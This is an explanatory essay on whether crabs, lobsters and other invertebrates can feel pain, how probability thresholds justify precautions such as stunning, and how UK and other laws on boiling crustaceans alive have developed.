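Two people can agree on how likely a crab is to feel pain and still disagree about what anyone owes it. Gândul's *Oamenii de știință cer interzicerea imediată a fierberii homarilor de vii*, a Romanian news report, describes such a disagreement, prompted by the 2026 experiment in which aspirin and lidocaine reduced the tail flips of Norway lobsters given electric shocks. Lynne Sneddon, who injected acid into the lips of trout in the early 2000s, called for Britain to ban boiling lobsters alive, and pointed out that nobody would accept boiling cows or chickens alive. Henrik Lauridsen of Aarhus University also thinks lobsters very probably feel pain, but he doesn't think this settles the matter. He says that people tolerate some suffering in recreational hunting, and that a ban is practical for large crustaceans but might be hard to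 apply to shrimps.

Governments disagree too. Norway, New Zealand and Austria prohibit boiling crustaceans alive, while Spain, Italy and France allow it, even though the same research is available in all six countries.

### Two ways of being wrong

People who deny a crab consideration leave it to suffer if it feels pain, but if it feels nothing, people who grant it consideration waste whatever they give up for it and sometimes harm someone else.

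Animal experiments illustrate both errors. Under a 2010 European Union directive, scientists should use the animals with the lowest capacity for pain. The directive protects octopuses but not crabs, and Passantino and colleagues describe pressure on laboratories to replace vertebrates with invertebrates. Laboratories may therefore use a crab in place of a mouse. If crabs feel pain, this only moves the suffering to an animal with no legal minimum standard of care. But if crabs feel nothing and the law protects them anyway, laboratories have less reason to replace mice with them and may go on hurting mice.

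The burden of unnecessary protection is easier to notice than the harm of neglect. A restaurant knows what it paid for a stunning machine, but it has no similar record of a lobster's pain. This is a reason to look harder for neglected suffering, though not to assume that neglect is always the worse mistake.

### When precaution pays

Suppose a precaution imposes a burden of 1 unit per animal, and neglecting an animal that feels does 20 units of harm. If the animal has a probability *p* of feeling, the expected harm of neglect is 20*p*. The precaution is justified when 20*p* is greater than 1, which is when *p* is above 5 per cent. People should therefore take it at 10 per cent, where the expected harm is 2 units, but not at 2 per cent, where it is 0.4.

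This assumes that the precaution prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a share *s* of a harm *h* and costs *c*, it pays when *p* is greater than *c*/(*s* × *h*). The threshold moves a long way as these numbers change:

| Cost of precaution | Harm of neglect | Share of harm prevented | Precaution pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | All | 5% |
| 4 | 20 | All | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | All | 1% |
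| 1 | 20 | Half | 10% |
| 30 | 20 | All | Never |

Stunning equipment costs about £3,500, according to David Jarrad, chief executive of the Shellfish Association of Great Britain, quoted in OKDIARIO's *Reino Unido prohíbe hervir langostas y pulpos vivos*. A business that kills 10,000 lobsters with one machine pays 35p for each, while one that kills 100 pays £35. If stunning a lobster that can feel were worth £7 (an invented figure), the larger business should buy the machine once the probability that lobsters feel exceeds 5 per cent, but the smaller one shouldn't buy it even if they certainly do. The smaller business could still kill them quickly with a knife, which takes some training and a few seconds.

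Each precaution has its own threshold of evidence, rather than each species having a single one. People can therefore owe a lobster a quick death without owing it every protection they give a dog.

The harm of neglecting an animal depends on how bad its pain would be, how long it would last and how much weight it deserves compared with human interests, so no experiment can show that the harm is 20 units rather than 2. Sneddon and Lauridsen could agree about *p* and still disagree about all three of these factors.

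### Very small chances and very large numbers

The number of animals doesn't affect the evidence threshold if the cost of precaution rises in proportion. Protecting twice as many crabs costs twice as much and prevents twice the expected harm. But if the cost is fixed, the threshold falls as the number of animals rises.

Suppose a pesticide ban would harm society by 1 million units and protect 10 trillion nematodes. If nematodes feel, and the pesticide would harm each by 20 units, the total harm to them is 200 trillion units. The ban would then prevent more expected harm than it causes if the probability that nematodes feel is above 1 in 200 million. Nobody can tell whether that probability is 1 in 100 million, which would justify the ban, or 1 in a billion, which would not.

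Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises to return with a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of his honesty seems to justify handing it over. The nematodes are so alike that presumably either trillions of them feel or none do. If the probability that they feel is 1 in 100 million, the ban has an expected benefit of 2 million units, twice its cost, but it will almost certainly do nothing for any animal that feels. Someone who always acted on expected benefit could spend nearly everything on such beings.

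One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Any cut-off looks arbitrary, because a being just below it gets nothing while one just above it might get a great deal. But the alternative is to make enormous sacrifices on the basis of numbers that people have more or less made up. This problem is no reason to distrust the calculation for crabs, because even a sceptic who has read the experiments would struggle to defend a probability as low as 1 in 100 million.

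### What makes a possibility worth considering

In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people have a duty to give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. They use 1 in 1,000 as an illustrative cut-off. They are writing about machines, but the principle applies equally to insects.

Consideration demands less than it may seem to. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, neglecting the animal in the first example above carries an expected loss of 0.02 units. People who considered the animal properly would still refuse to give up 1 unit to protect it, but they should take any precaution that requires giving up less than 0.02 units.

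Birch calls a being a *sentience candidate* if the evidence meets two conditions, neither of which sets a numerical threshold. The evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. Octopuses, crabs, lobsters and adult insects qualify. Insect larvae, spiders and nematodes are *investigation priorities*, meaning that further research could plausibly make them candidates and that human activity affects them in ways that might then call for precautions.

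Requiring usable evidence is a sensible answer to the pesticide problem, because people can study nematodes without first banning pesticides. But whether a nematode suffers doesn't depend on whether anyone knows how to help it, so the requirement is best understood as a rule about policy that doesn't settle which beings matter.

Birch holds that once a being is a candidate, creating risks of suffering for it without asking which precautions would be proportionate is reckless or negligent. He wants citizens' panels to decide which precautions are proportionate by judging whether each measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. His proposals for the panels to debate include a ban on octopus farming, a licensing scheme for insect farms, and a ban on slaughter methods that needlessly prolong suffering, such as boiling animals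 alive without stunning them.

Sneddon and Lauridsen are in effect arguing about consistency, since she compares lobsters with chickens and he compares boiling with hunting. The comparison with chickens is closer, because a cook can easily kill a lobster another way, whereas even a careful hunter can't guarantee a clean shot.

Birch's term "realistic" is vague, so two panels could disagree about whether a 2 per cent chance qualifies. But a precise cut-off helps less than one might expect, because the people who set it have no precise probabilities to compare with it.

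### Which hypothesis needs refuting

Key and colleagues treat "no feeling" as the null hypothesis, which others must refute. Kristin Andrews's 2024 article, subtitled *Shifting the Null Hypothesis in Consciousness Science*, proposes instead that researchers start by assuming that all animals are conscious.

The choice of null hypothesis determines which mistake scientists guard against. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher will reject a true null hypothesis in about one test in 20, but may fail to reject a false one much more often, especially in a small experiment. Starting from the null hypothesis that fish feel nothing therefore mainly protects against attributing pain to fish that have none, while starting from the hypothesis that they do feel mainly protects against overlooking their pain.

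Key's starting assumption of "no feeling" is useful in the laboratory because it encourages researchers to look for missing controls, like the one in Crook's octopus experiment, before they announce a discovery. It is a poor rule for deciding how to treat animals while the evidence is incomplete, because failing to refute it doesn't make it true. Someone who protects an animal only once they are 95 per cent sure that it feels is acting as though the precaution were 95 per cent as bad as the suffering it might prevent. That might be right for an extremely expensive measure, but hardly for a quicker way of killing a lobster. Seth argues, against Key, that the nature of pain obliges people to allow for it wherever doubt remains.

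Andrews supports her proposal with the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*. *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* (Quaid, 2025) summarises her argument and quotes her article at length. The worms have nociceptors, and they learn associations involving taste, smell and temperature. Morphine changes how quickly they respond to heat, depending on the dose. Different circuits in their brain combine sensory information before they act. Andrews concludes that they meet four of the eight criteria that Birch and colleagues used in 2021, which amounts to "substantial evidence" of sentience on that scale. Hungry worms will also cross a noxious area to reach food, although Birch and colleagues suspect that one reflex is merely inhibiting another.

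Most scientists have assumed that nematodes feel nothing. Andrews concludes that markers can't show where consciousness stops, and that researchers would learn more by asking what each animal's consciousness is like.

One could equally infer that the scale is too generous. Isolated spinal cords and other subjects that presumably feel nothing pass some of the same tests, so a worm's high score isn't surprising. Andrews's proposal makes more sense as a research strategy, since scientists who assume that worms feel nothing have little reason to look for signs that they do. It is less useful to a government with limited money, because assuming that crabs and nematodes are both conscious doesn't help it choose which to protect.

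In practice, the starting hypothesis may matter less than this dispute suggests. One person might start out thinking an animal is 5 per cent likely to feel, and another might start at 95 per cent. If both then see evidence that is 20 times as likely if the animal feels than if it doesn't, the doubter's odds rise from 1:19 to 20:19, or about 51 per cent, and the believer ends up at about 99.7 per cent. Both should then take any precaution with a threshold of 5 per cent. If a precaution is so expensive that its threshold is 80 per cent, they will still disagree about whether to take it.

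### What fisheries scientists object to

Some of the strongest opposition to acting early comes from people who study fisheries. In *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates*, Ben Diggles, Robert Arlinghaus and colleagues (2024) say they support animal welfare but want lawmakers to rely on scientifically validated measures. They warn that laws based on weak evidence of feeling are a political choice and could have serious unintended consequences, including for the human food supply.

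A workable rule needs something to measure. An inspector can count injuries and deaths in a tank of crabs, but not feelings. Standards based on health would also help crabs if they can suffer, although a healthy animal can still die painfully.

Unintended consequences are also a problem. Jarrad warns that the price of stunning equipment could lead restaurants to import frozen shellfish instead. If 40 of every 100 lobsters then came from abroad and died just as badly, a measure that would otherwise have prevented all the harm would prevent only 60 per cent of it, and the threshold in the first example would rise from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent. If the imported animals died more painfully, the measure might do more harm than good. The burden also falls unevenly. Neve reports in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive* that shellfish make up 90 per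 cent of the catch landed in Wales.

These are good reasons to reject expensive or badly designed measures, but not to wait for strong evidence before taking cheap ones. Diggles and colleagues call early legislation a political choice, but so is leaving a practice alone until the science is firm.

In 2005 an expert panel of the European Food Safety Authority recommended protecting decapods, such as crabs, in experiments. EU lawmakers left them out of the 2010 directive because critics had disputed that the panel's evidence was conclusive. Many of the experiments that now support the case for protecting them, including those on hermit crabs choosing between shells, came out after the panel reported. The exclusion was defensible if protection required conclusive studies, but much less so if it required only a realistic possibility that decapods are sentient.

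### The New York Declaration and the British law

Andrews, Birch and Sebo disagree about where to start, but all three helped to draft the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of April 2024. According to the declaration, there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. The signatories hold that it would be irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect these animals.

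The declaration commits its signatories to little, which helps explain why nearly 600 academics have signed it. It calls on people to consider risks to an animal's welfare but doesn't specify any precautions. People with thresholds of 1 per cent and 30 per cent can both sign it, and a government could follow it by considering the welfare of insects and then changing nothing. The supporting examples are mostly behavioural, such as bumblebees rolling balls and anxious crayfish avoiding bright light, so the declaration is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares Key's view of what feeling requires.

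Britain had already gone further in November 2021, when the government announced that it would add decapods and cephalopods to its animal sentience bill, which became law in 2022. The minister, Zac Goldsmith, said that "the science is now clear that decapods and cephalopods can feel pain" (quoted in Snopes' *Boiling Lobsters Alive May Eventually Be Illegal in the UK*, 2021). Birch and colleagues, whose review for the government came out the same month, had graded the strength of the evidence without claiming certainty. Goldsmith claimed more certainty than he needed, since a good chance of pain would have justified the change.

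Behavioural and neural evidence both contributed to those grades. True crabs met three neural criteria and two behavioural ones. The evidence would have been graded only "substantial" on the neural criteria alone, and "some" on the behavioural ones alone. Behaviour probably contributed more than this count suggests, because the response to drugs is classed as a neural criterion. The reviewers didn't require the kind of circuit Key looks for, or even a known pathway from a crab's nociceptors to the integrating regions of its brain.

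The law also matches the evidence only loosely in borderline cases. It covers all decapods, but Birch's 2024 book treats one suborder, which includes many farmed prawns, as only an investigation priority. The law omits insects, though Birch considers adult insects sentience candidates.

Recognition under the Act brought fewer duties than the word suggests. A committee of experts reports on whether ministers have taken the welfare of sentient animals into account, but hurting a crab does not break this law. Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, reproduces an open letter in which 126 academics and professionals object to gaps in the law. British law on animal experiments covers octopuses but not crabs, and the main Animal Welfare Act covers neither. Ministers can add insects to the list of sentient animals, but no procedure exists for deciding when the evidence is good enough, and the signatories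 ask for one.

### Boiling lobsters alive

The most concrete result for crabs and lobsters comes from older regulations on killing animals. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) sets out a legal argument that the Animal Law Foundation, a charity, put to the Welsh Government:

1. The regulations forbid anyone who kills a decapod to cause it avoidable pain, distress or suffering.
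2. Parliament has recognised decapods as sentient.
3. Boiling a lobster alive causes suffering that can last for minutes, and faster methods are available.
4. Therefore, boiling lobsters alive is already illegal.

Evidence from behaviour and nerves supports the second step, but the argument also depends on comparing methods. According to Hedges, in *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong*, a lobster can take more than two minutes to die in boiling water, whereas a competent person can split one lengthwise in about ten seconds. The word "avoidable" serves much the same purpose as Birch's demand for proportion. Because the alternative takes so little time and effort, boiling can be wrong even if the probability of pain isn't high, though a court might want more than a probability.

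The foundation had already used this argument in England and threatened legal action, as Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) describes. In December 2025 Defra, the environment department, published its *Animal welfare strategy for England*, in which it promised guidance "clarifying that live boiling is not an acceptable killing method". The guidance would explain what existing law requires, though some newspapers reported it as a new law, including The Independent in *Boiling live lobsters to be banned in animal rights reforms*.

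Shellfish traders also wanted an explanation. SAGB (2026) observed in January that the regulations seemed to apply to decapods, but that the government had never told businesses or consumers what they meant in practice. At the end of March, the minister Angela Eagle could still say only that the guidance would appear (Parallel Parliament, *Cephalopods and Shellfish*, 2026). The Welsh Government later also declared boiling unacceptable, but Hedges, a member of the Welsh parliament, complained that officials were still drafting guidance while restaurants kept dropping conscious lobsters into boiling water.

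In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Shellfish* (2026), Eagle called the government's approach to decapods "evidence-based and proportionate". According to Plant Based News' *Will The UK Finally Ban Boiling Crabs Alive For Food?*, the 2021 review had also recommended a ban on selling live decapods to people without the skill to handle them. Yet Parallel Parliament's *Shellfish* (2025) records Eagle saying that there were no plans to ban live sales to the public. In November, the Animal Welfare Committee (2026) still listed a broader review of how people catch, land and handle these animals as a later project. The promised guidance on killing doesn't mention octopuses, even though the evidence that they feel is stronger than the evidence that crabs do.

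Boiling was an easier target for the government than live sales because a law already forbade avoidable suffering and a cheap alternative existed. The evidence of sentience can't explain why the government acted on boiling first, since both practices involve the same animals. Public opinion may also have helped. In a YouGov poll that Restaurant Online cites, almost 80 per cent of people called it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if the animals feel pain. Since the question was conditional on the animals feeling pain, the answers show what people value, not how likely they think it is that the animals do.

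British law relies heavily on the idea of "unnecessary suffering", which allows people to cause pain for purposes the law accepts. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Animal welfare strategy for England 2025* (2026) questions whether that idea is still adequate and suggests extending the Animal Welfare Act to crabs and octopuses. If Parliament did so, courts would have to decide which human purposes, such as making food cheaper, justify hurting a crab.
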